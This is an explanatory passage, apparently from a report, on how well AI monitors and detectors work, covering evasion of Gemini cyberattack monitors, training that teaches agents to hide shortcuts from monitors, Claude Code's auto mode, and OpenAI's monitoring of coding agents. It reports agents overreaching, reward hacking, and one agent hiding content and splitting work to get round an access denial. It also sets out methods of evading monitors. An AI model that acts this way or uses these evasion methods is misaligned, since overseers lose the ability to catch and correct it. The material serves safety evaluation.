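| A, with evasion | multiplies by 100 | divides by about 2 |
| B, no evasion | multiplies by about 5 | divides by 160 |
| B, with evasion | multiplies by about 2.5 | divides by 1.6 |

Under evasion, a flag is somewhat weaker evidence of harm, but the absence of a flag from B is almost no evidence against it, because B's recall has halved while its miss rate has risen a hundredfold. Evasion therefore does the most damage to monitors that overseers use to rule out harm.

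An overseer may see no sign that a monitor is being evaded, as when a new language model defeats an AI-text detector. If evasion reduces the number of harmful actions that monitor A catches from 80 to 50 out of 100, in a million actions overall, its total flags fall only from about 5,080 to 5,050, because about 5,000 of them are false positives. Reviewers confirm fewer harmful actions, but the same could happen if misconduct had become rarer.

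An evader can also keep trying. If a monitor misses each attempt independently with probability m, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − m)^k. With A's normal miss rate of 20%, at least one of ten attempts gets through 89% of the time. With B's normal miss rate of 0.5%, the chance is 5% for ten attempts and 39% for a hundred. The first success takes an average of 5 attempts against A and 200 against B, and every failed attempt leaves a flag for the overseer to find.

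Real attempts to evade a monitor are seldom independent. Many monitors give the same verdict each time they score the same text, so repeating a request unchanged doesn't help the evader. Karne's reasoning monitor is an exception, because its verdicts varied from run to run. But a change that works once will often work again. For that reason, the red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers++ counted strategies that succeeded on several questions, not single lucky answers.

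### Red-teaming the Gemini monitors

Kramár and colleagues tested their cyberattack monitors on two kinds of disguised request. In the first test, they applied publicly known jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) to their short attacks. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a new disguise for each attack. A disguise can make a request harmless, in which case a monitor would be right not to flag it, so the researchers had another model check that the disguised requests still produced harmful answers.

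| Monitor | Plain attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | New disguises missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructions | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructions | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% |

The selected probe and Flash missed the same share of plain attacks, but the probe missed twice as many newly disguised attacks as Flash did. The published percentages fit 431 attacks in each of these two tests, so the gap is much too large to be chance. The absence of a flag from either monitor divides the odds that a prompt is a plain attack rather than an ordinary prompt by about 12. For newly disguised attacks, it divides the odds by only 2.3 for the probe and 4.8 for Flash. The disguises weaken the evidence from a flag less. A flag from the probe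 still multiplies the odds of an attack by about 82, down from 130 for plain attacks.

A test with known jailbreaks alone would have ranked the two monitors in the wrong order. The selected probe missed fewer of the known jailbreaks than of the plain attacks, perhaps because well-known tricks leave obvious traces. An overseer who tests only with published attacks could easily conclude that a monitor resists evasion in general when it resists only old methods.

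A version of the same probe design that combined token scores differently missed 23.0% of the new disguises, close to Flash's figure, so these results don't show that probes are always easier to evade than language models. But that version flagged 12.8% of harmless security questions, compared with 6.7% for the selected version.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its disguises in one attempt, without feedback on which ones worked. An earlier, more complicated attacker that received feedback and tried again did not do significantly better, though skilled people with more time might. Automated attackers can also exploit flaws in the test. In early runs of a program that searched for better attacks, the scoring counted a missing response as a success, so the program scored well by crashing the servers.

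A monitor's measured miss rate can depend heavily on how testers generate the attacks. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method.

### The same edits in human text

The claim that evasion does not affect false positives assumes that only evaders make the changes that help text escape detection. This assumption often fails for AI-text detectors, because honest writers also use grammar and formatting tools, which can alter a text in some of the same ways.

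In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) made the same edits to human and AI texts and ran nine open detectors on both. They used half of the unaltered human texts to set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of them, then measured results on the other half. The table shows how two of the edits affected Binoculars.

| Texts | Recall | Human texts flagged | Effect of a flag on the odds of AI writing |
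|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 74% | 1% | multiplies by 74 |
| Edit that a reader can't see | 80% | 62% | multiplies by 1.3 |
| Edit to the wording | 30% | at most 0.3% | multiplies by at least 100 |

The edit to the wording raised the miss rate from 26% to 70% without causing false accusations, so a flag remained strong evidence, but the absence of a flag became weak evidence. The invisible edit raised recall slightly, but a flag on a text with this edit was almost worthless as evidence.

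Testing with edits to only the AI texts would hide this failure and even make the detector look better. When Shill and Nandi compared AI texts containing the invisible edit with unaltered human texts, Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.99. When the human texts had the edit too, it fell to 0.65. They tried 162 combinations of detector and edit on two collections of text. When only the AI texts were edited, as is usual, 39 of these combinations seemed to raise the AUROC, 31 significantly. None produced a significant gain when both groups of text had the same edit.

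Other detectors did worse than Binoculars. The log-likelihood detector flagged 98% of human texts with the invisible edit in one collection and all 1,440 in the other. Replacing the language model behind Fast-DetectGPT with a stronger one improved its AUROC on unaltered text from 0.83 to 0.85 but raised the share of edited human texts it flagged from 2% to nearly 100%.

How far to trust a flag therefore depends on how often honest texts contain such edits. If 5% of them do, Binoculars' false positive rate is about 4% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 62%), and a flag multiplies the odds of AI writing by about 18 instead of 74. This is an average across writers. A flag is negligible evidence against those whose text contains the edit and much stronger evidence against the rest, although the detector gives everyone the same verdict. Someone could also make the edit to another person's work to get it flagged,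 much as the attackers in Zanolini's payment tests tried to get correct payments blocked.

Simply cleaning the text before scoring it counters the invisible edit. This brought the log-likelihood detector's false positive rate back down from 98.5% to 1.0% and returned all nine detectors to roughly their original performance. A detector that already cleans its input would not have the problem. Cleaning could not reverse the edit to the wording, and an overly aggressive version raised false positives on unaltered human texts for four of the nine detectors. Shill and Nandi used English texts collected in 2024 and tested no commercial products, so their exact figures may not apply to current services.

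### Training that teaches a model to evade

Evasion can occur without an outside adversary. Developers often train agents by rewarding completed tasks and penalising violations that a monitor flags. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that such training can favour violations the monitor misses.

The incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose breaking a rule earns an agent an extra reward g, and each flag costs it a penalty P. False alarms penalise honest work too, so breaking the rule pays when:

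g > (recall − false positive rate) × P

Monitors A and B deter violations equally well by this measure, since the difference is 79.5 percentage points for both. If the penalty is 20 and a violation earns an extra reward of 10, the violation also raises the agent's average penalty by 15.9, so the agent loses more than it gains.

However, that average can hide a gap. Suppose six kinds of violation are equally common, and A catches 90% of five kinds but only 30% of the sixth. Its overall recall is still 80%, but the agent loses only 5.9 on average for the sixth kind, so training rewards it. If the agent drops the other five kinds and keeps the sixth, A's recall falls from 80% to 30%, even though nobody has tried to defeat it. A better monitor would narrow the gap. Baum accepts that this helps but doubts that it solves the problem, because further training can also make the agent better at evading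 the monitor.

Google has measured something similar in a real training run, a small one that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model's use of words related to shortcuts fell by 61%, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains these figures, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the company's approach to the model's safety.

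During this run, the miss rate of a monitor that flags shortcuts only when the written reasoning mentions them would have risen from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the monitor would have gone from catching 89 and missing 11 to catching about 80 and missing 46. An overseer who counted flags would have seen what looked like a modest improvement, although undetected shortcuts had quadrupled.

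In a comparable run after Google stopped the penalty from affecting the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though we can't tell from two small runs how large the effect would be elsewhere. Penalties on the reasoning may not be the only cause. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that a common training term, which discourages a model from drifting far from its earlier behaviour, led a model to cheat while its reasoning described honest attempts to solve the task.

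An agent's reasoning has been a valuable source of evidence for monitors, so losing sight of it matters. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, a language-model monitor that read an agent's reasoning caught reward hacking much better than one that saw only actions and outputs. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. It summarises *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026).

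### Reducing the damage

Developers can retrain a monitor on the evasions that testers find. The *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says AI companies use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, says the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers still found a way past every system they tested. The comparison covers everything that changed between the generations, so it doesn't isolate the effect of retraining.

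Recall rose greatly when Karne retrained Qwen3Guard, and the test isolated the effect of retraining. However, the test requests resembled those in the training data, whereas an evader would look for requests that don't. Retraining is worthwhile because it closes known gaps and makes new ones slower to find, but a low miss rate on past attacks is weak evidence that the monitor will catch future ones.

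Lowering the threshold can recover some misses if the disguised cases still score higher than most harmless ones, but they often score only a little higher. When only the AI texts had their wording edited, the AUROC of Binoculars, an AI-text detector, fell from 0.85 to 0.67, so no threshold could have restored its original performance.

One probe in the Gemini study, which used the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, missed only 3.9% of the new disguises. When it didn't flag a prompt, the odds of an attack still fell by a factor of about 25, compared with 2.3 for the selected probe. But it flagged 1.9% of ordinary short prompts, 17% of harmless security questions and 44% of long harmless prompts. Blocking every flagged prompt would make the service unusable for many people. The probe could serve as the first stage of a cascade, but the second stage would then have to read nearly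 half of the long prompts, which take the most computation. These results are only indirect evidence for pairing more flags with milder responses, because they come from a different probe design rather than the selected probe with a lower threshold.

An operator can limit an evader's attempts by counting the flags those attempts trigger. Suppose the operator suspends an account at its third flag. Even if evasion has raised the miss rate to 50%, an evader who could otherwise continue indefinitely gets an average of only three harmful requests through before the suspension, assuming independent errors.

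This works only if honest users rarely reach the limit. With A's false positive rate of 0.5%, about 88% of honest users who make 1,000 requests would collect at least three flags. At 0.05%, about the rate at which Anthropic's production-grade system refused real traffic, 1.4% would. A monitor with few false positives is much better suited to this than one with few misses. The operator could instead compare each account's flag rate with that of similar users, which would identify evaders more slowly but treat heavy users more fairly.

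The case for such limits rests mostly on arithmetic like this. Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they suggest adding measures aimed at users, but they did not test any. Google lists account enforcement and a trusted-access programme among its safeguards for Gemini 4 Argon. An evader who can easily open new accounts escapes the limit. An overseer of AI agents has an advantage because many sessions run the same model, so a confirmed violation in one is a reason to examine the others.

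Some safeguards work even if a monitor notices nothing. For example, an agent with no internet connection can't attack an outside system over the internet. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes changes the institute made after agents in one of its tests acted against real people. The institute tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests. It had originally provided internet access to give agents the tools a real attacker would have, so restricting it can make a test less realistic or an agent less useful.

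Nobody has measured how much harm these restrictions prevent, but the case for them doesn't depend on an estimated miss rate, the figure that evasion makes least reliable. They should come first where a single miss could be disastrous. Verma (2026) objects in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind AI's capabilities, and that nobody can contain what they can't see. The objection is strongest for harm that an agent can do with access it legitimately needs. A coding agent cut off from the internet can still sabotage the code it is writing, and the overseer would need a monitor or a careful reviewer to detect it.

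## Coding-agent monitors in use and the human review they replace

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests, and warned that people stop reading them closely. Users could avoid the requests by confining the agent to a sandbox, which takes effort to maintain, or by switching off all checks. Auto mode instead has a monitor approve or block actions in the user's place. It became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

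### How auto mode decides

Many actions never reach the monitor. These include reading and searching files, and editing files inside the project folder, since users can normally undo those edits with version control (software that keeps earlier versions of each file). Users can also allow particular commands in advance, but auto mode suspends any permission broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.

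Everything else, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and web requests, goes to a two-stage cascade. In the first stage, a language model is told to block if in doubt and gives a one-word verdict. If it flags the action, the same model rereads the material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Only the last instruction differs between the stages, so the second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first.

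Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which the agent overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

On the real actions, a flag from the first stage multiplies the odds of overreach by about 11, while a block by the whole system multiplies them by about 210. But passing the whole system is weaker evidence that an action is not overreach. It divides the odds by about 6, while passing the first stage alone divides them by about 14.

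The table also suggests that an auditor with limited time should look for misses first among the actions that the first stage flags and the second stage clears, which account for about 60% of the misses. They include about 10% of all overreaching actions and 8% of all harmless ones, so they are slightly more likely to be overreaching than the average action. Their odds of being overreaching are about 18 times those of actions that the first stage lets through.

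These estimates are rough because there were only 52 overreaching actions. A miss rate of 17% corresponds to 9 misses, which gives a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. When the whole system does not flag an action, the odds that the action is overreaching could therefore fall by a factor of as little as 3 or as much as 11. The first stage's 6.6% miss rate is harder to interpret because it does not match a whole number of misses (3 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%), and Anthropic does not explain the figure.

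The sample may also make the monitor look better than it is. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. This selection creates a form of verification bias because it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which a monitor might miss more often.

### Why a false alarm costs so little

A false alarm in auto mode usually just makes the agent retry, which typically wastes little time. Suppose one checked action in 10,000 is harmful. Under the cost rule, blocking is then worthwhile if a miss is more than about 48 times as bad as a false alarm. The incidents that led Anthropic to build auto mode include an agent uploading an engineer's access token and another attempting to alter a production database. Either could easily be thousands of times as bad as a false alarm.

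If every block ended the session, 55% of harmless sessions with 200 checked actions would end early, assuming the monitor's errors are independent. If the agent can retry after a block instead, such a session needs less than one retry on average.

The handover to the user happens after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, and false alarms alone should seldom trigger it. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would almost never occur, and twenty would take about 5,000 harmless checked actions to accumulate. A harmless session that reaches either limit has therefore probably run into something that repeatedly triggers the monitor, which a person can sort out.

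The limits offer less protection against an agent that persists with a harmful goal. If the monitor misses each attempt independently 17% of the time, there is a 43% chance that at least one of the first three attempts gets through. The real chance could be higher if the agent learns from the reasons it receives.

The number of blocks does not show how many were justified. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful. False alarms alone would produce that share if auto mode checked about 26 harmless actions in each session.

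### Mistakes about consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. It might also treat one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the monitor's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

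The monitor's input also affects its balance of errors. It is normally given the user's messages and the agent's commands. When Anthropic added the agent's explanations and the results of its commands, the monitor did worse on overreaching actions. When Anthropic gave it only the commands, it had its lowest miss rate but blocked actions that users had clearly requested. Without the user's messages, the monitor can't distinguish a dangerous command the user requested from the same command run without a request, so it has to block both or allow both.

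### An independent test on ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on 128 requests that were clear in purpose but vague about their limits. The requests covered four maintenance tasks: deleting old branches of code, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. In one request, the user said that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", and the environment also contained similarly named jobs that the agent had to leave alone.

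Fixed rules determined which items each request authorised. A Claude model judged each of the agent's actions against those rules, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 actions. The table gives the results for the 253 actions that would have changed something.

| | Unauthorised, blocked | Unauthorised, allowed | Authorised, blocked | Authorised, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the monitor checked | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
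| File edits it never saw | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Overall, auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. On the 160 actions that the monitor checked, it blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so a block was no evidence that an action was unauthorised. The published counts imply that even on cluster jobs, the task where the monitor did best, a block multiplied the odds that an action was unauthorised by only about 1.4.

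When the request involved production systems or other high-impact targets, auto mode blocked 25% of unauthorised actions, up from 12% for low-impact targets. But it also blocked 35% of authorised actions, up from 9%. It behaved like a monitor with a lower threshold, blocking more actions overall but getting no better at telling unauthorised actions from authorised ones.

The other 93 actions were edits to files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited the file that recorded which jobs or stored objects existed. These edits caused 49 of the 78 misses on the file-deletion task. Anthropic exempts such edits because version control makes them easy to review, but this is less reassuring when a live system may act on the file before anyone reviews it.

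The 81% and the 17% can both be correct, because a miss rate depends on which harmful actions are in the sample. Ji and colleagues deliberately tested the monitor's known weakness, deciding what a user has consented to, and placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. They say their result does not contradict Anthropic's. If half of a workplace's harmful actions resembled one sample and half resembled the other, the monitor would miss about 49% of them. The false positive rates differ for a similar reason. Most actions in an ordinary coding session are routine, while every request in the stress test involved deleting, cancelling or restarting something.

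The stress test is more relevant to someone who uses an agent to manage shared servers, while Anthropic's figures are more relevant to someone who uses it to write code in a private project. The stress test used one model, simulated tools and a single run of each request. Auto mode also made little difference to the outcome on its tasks. The agent completed 32.8% of them safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

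### Harm that the command does not reveal

Some dangerous commands look exactly like safe ones. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes, so the same command can remove temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

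To test this, the researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Without an approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% under auto mode. Auto mode also blocked the command in 3.9% of the harmless twins. The researchers ran both stages with Claude Code's own rules but used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so the results reflect auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic sells.

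A stricter monitor would not solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues gave a language-model monitor the full conversation, only 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, but the monitor blocked 61.8% of the matching harmless tasks. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and gives the monitor a short list of what changed. If the monitor blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the harmless ones, so a block multiplied the odds that a command was harmful by about 84.

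Approval with Caper took about three seconds per command, roughly the same as with the language model without the list of changes, which makes Caper a promising way to reduce both kinds of error at once. However, a malicious tool could detect the sandbox and delay the damage until later, and the tests included no attacker who tried this.

### How well people review the same commands

A monitor that misses 17% of overreaching actions may still be better than the review it replaces. Anthropic tested this in an experiment, published in August 2026, with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers used Claude Code in a practice environment and knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. They also ran auto mode on the same commands.

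| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped 89%. Adding this kind of human review to auto mode would have brought almost no benefit, raising the share stopped to 89.6%, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. They would have caught about 16 of those if their catches had been independent of auto mode's.

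The testers also did worse as requests accumulated. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have clicked through requests faster from the start, which would exaggerate the decline.

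The experiment gives no false positive rate for the testers or auto mode, and a monitor could have stopped every dangerous command by blocking everything. Auto mode's false positive rate was low in March, so overblocking probably doesn't explain its lead. The best available guide to the testers' rate is everyday use, where people reject 3% of requests. If the testers rejected harmless commands at that rate, a rejection would multiply the odds of danger by about 4.5, while an approval would divide them by only about 1.1. A person's approval would then be almost no evidence that a command was safe.

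Users approve 97% of commands in everyday use, but they may still be reviewing them carefully. If fewer than 3% of commands are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve more than 97%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands. But people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, so the two rates are hard to compare.

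The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, so they might have been less careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is large enough to be good evidence that auto mode catches obviously dangerous commands more often than people clicking through routine requests do. It doesn't show that auto mode matches a person carefully checking one important command, and Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

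For many users, the realistic alternative to a monitor is no review at all. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A monitor that catches even half of the dangerous actions is a clear improvement over no review.

### Flagged sessions and commissioned tests

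Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A language model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

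This comparison has a selection problem, because it leaves out how often each kind of session was flagged. Suppose that users ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and that 10 in each mode contained serious harm, all of them flagged. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, although the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode sessions might be flagged more often just because they run longer. Users also choose their mode, and those with riskier work may prefer manual approval. Dividing the harmful sessions by all sessions in each mode would remove the problem with flagging, but not the one with users' choices.

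Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode for Anthropic by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld others. Anthropic then gave the monitor more context, such as whether a code repository was public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. When retested on attacks Anthropic had not seen, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

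Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes the attacks Apollo had shared, so it slightly overstates the likely gain on new ones. If the miss rate on unseen attacks also started at 12%, the published changes would bring it to about 8% (half of the 12% missed before, plus 2% of the 88% caught before). This is still a substantial improvement on attacks the developers could not tune against. Anthropic gives no new false positive rate, so some of the gain could have come from blocking more actions of every kind.

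Trajectory Labs, another company working for Anthropic, tested whether hidden instructions in web pages and tool results could hijack the agent. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only about 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, which left almost nothing for auto mode to prevent, so the result is mainly evidence of the models' own resistance to these attacks.

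### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have found similar failures in people whose job is to look for danger. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Cancers made up about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted ones. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

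The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic, 20% compared with 27%, though this difference could be due to chance. The pattern suggests that they required stronger evidence before reporting cancer when it was rare. The laboratory session differed from the clinic in other ways. But Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since the radiologists should have tried harder when they thought patients were waiting for an answer.

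Other experiments support this explanation. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of how people search for rare and common targets. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average, but it is unlikely to account for an effect this large.

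A shift in threshold may also explain part of the testers' decline in Anthropic's experiment, since they learned from each harmless request that requests were usually safe. If so, they should have rejected fewer harmless requests too as the session went on. If they stopped reading instead, their decisions would have depended less and less on the commands. Rejection rates for harmless requests would help distinguish these explanations. Rarity probably doesn't explain the whole decline, since the radiologists still caught 70% of rare cancers. Permission requests interrupt people who are trying to do something else, whereas finding cancer is the radiologist's task.

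### Sending flags to human reviewers

When people review only the actions a monitor flags, the monitor's precision is the share of the cases they read that are harmful. Suppose again that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that reviewers receive everything auto mode would block. About 2% of the cases they read would be harmful, compared with 0.01% if they read every action. That rate is much higher, but most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues analysed had rare targets at rates of 2% to 5%, and participants still became much less willing to report a target. If the reviewers missed 30% of the harmful cases sent to them, as the radiologists did, auto mode and the reviewers together would catch only 58% of harmful actions.

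Adding another automatic check before the human review could therefore catch more harmful actions overall, even though the check would miss some itself. Suppose it removed 95% of the false alarms and 10% of the real catches. About 27% of the cases reaching reviewers would then be harmful. More harmful actions would be caught than before if the reviewers' miss rate fell from 30% to below about 22%. The experiments make that drop plausible, but nobody has measured it for people reviewing AI agents.

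These experiments varied how often targets appeared, not how often alarms were false. Axelsson cites more direct evidence from power stations and factories, where people lost trust in unreliable alarms. Both kinds of evidence suggest that reviewers who repeatedly find no problems will start to expect none.

Overseers could also plant harmful cases among the flags. In a queue of 1,000 flags with 20 real cases, adding 100 planted ones would raise the harmful share from 2% to about 11% and let overseers measure the reviewers' miss rate. The evidence that this improves detection is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study of seven changes, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, raised the detection of rare ones, and they also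 increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did no better than having two people screen each case. Planted cases are worth using to measure reviewers, but they may not make reviewers more alert.

In the experiments analysed by Caruso and colleagues, people who learned after every case whether they had been right became even more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because they were repeatedly told there had been nothing to find. Summaries after a block of cases had no clear effect, though all the evidence for this came from one publication. A review tool that confirms every correct dismissal of a false alarm might therefore increase misses.

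### OpenAI's internal monitoring

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents sends very few alerts to people. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a language model reads each session after it ends, including the agent's reasoning, and rates anything suspicious by severity. In five months it reviewed tens of millions of sessions, of which about 1,000 led to moderate-severity alerts. Many of these came from the company's own red-teaming. No real session reached the highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming.

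That is about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to investigate each one. If the total was at least 20 million sessions, the false positive rate for these alerts was at most about 0.005%. Auto mode's per-action rate of 0.4%, applied to each session, would have produced about 80,000 false alarms. OpenAI needs the lower rate because its alerts take up a person's time, while an alert in auto mode usually makes the agent retry.

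OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on varied real traffic, IT Brief UK reports. The monitor flagged every session that employees had reported independently, but employees are likely to notice the more obvious cases. It also scored perfectly in a test where agents tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI said the test was easier than real use in several respects.

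The lack of top-severity alerts is hard to interpret without a miss rate. If the monitor caught half of top-severity sessions, independently of one another, up to four could have occurred without an alert, at 95% confidence. If it caught one in ten, up to 28 could have. Sessions in which an agent was actively hiding its aims would probably be the hardest to catch.

The alerts were still useful without a known miss rate, because a confirmed catch can reveal a problem worth fixing. In one case, an agent that had been denied access tried to get round the restriction by hiding suspicious content and splitting the work into innocent-looking steps. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made such incidents less common.

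Reviewing sessions after they end cannot stop the first harmful act. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a stricter system for its research and training. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes a cascade in which classifiers check the model's activations at every token and pass anomalies to automated investigators. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the monitored models. High-priority alerts go straight to security and research staff, who must pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

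Reviewers who have seen many false alarms will be inclined to dismiss the next alert, but under this rule a doubtful case leads to a pause. The rule should therefore reduce misses by reviewers but cause more unnecessary pauses. It could still fail if reviewers start accepting weak proof that an alert is false, which OpenAI could test for by planting alerts about staged attacks.

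## AI-text detectors in universities and population surveys

A false alarm in a coding tool usually leads to a retry, but a student whose essay an AI-text detector wrongly flags may face a disciplinary hearing. Researchers also run these detectors on thousands of texts to estimate how much of a population's writing comes from AI. There, a wrong flag affects only the estimated percentage, which the researchers can adjust. Error rates that are too high for judging one person can therefore be acceptable in a survey.

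### Washington State University's decision

In February 2026, Washington State University (WSU) cancelled its contract for the AI detector sold by Turnitin, a company best known for its plagiarism checker. Vice Provost Bill Davis gave the reasons in a memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026). Some of its figures are counts and others rest on an assumption:

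| Figure in the memo | Basis |
|---|---|
| 148,547 assessments checked in autumn 2024 | Counted |
| False positive rate of 1% | Assumed, from the low end of the 1% to 2% that the memo attributes to Turnitin and calls disputed |
| Almost 1,485 assessments wrongly flagged | Calculated from the two figures above |
| 33% of AI cases before hearing boards in 2023–2025 ended "not responsible" because a detector was the only evidence | Counted, but with no total number of cases |

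Even if the 1% false positive rate is right, 1,485 false positives is too high, because Davis applied the rate to every assessment, including any that AI had written. If a fifth were AI-written, there would be about 1,190 false positives. Davis also doesn't report how many assessments the detector flagged, and an instructor would need that number to judge how far to trust a flag. Suppose 5% of the assessments were AI-written and the detector caught 80% of those. It would have flagged about 7,350 assessments, 19% of them wrongly. If only 1% were AI-written, more than half of the flags would have been wrong.

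A finding of "not responsible" means that the hearing board judged the evidence too weak. The student may still have used AI, so the boards' 33% is not an error rate for the detector. The figure does show that instructors brought charges based only on a detector's output, which university policy already prohibited when Davis wrote the memo. The boards rejected those charges, but only after the students had been through the process. Davis reports growing distress and anger among students over false accusations.

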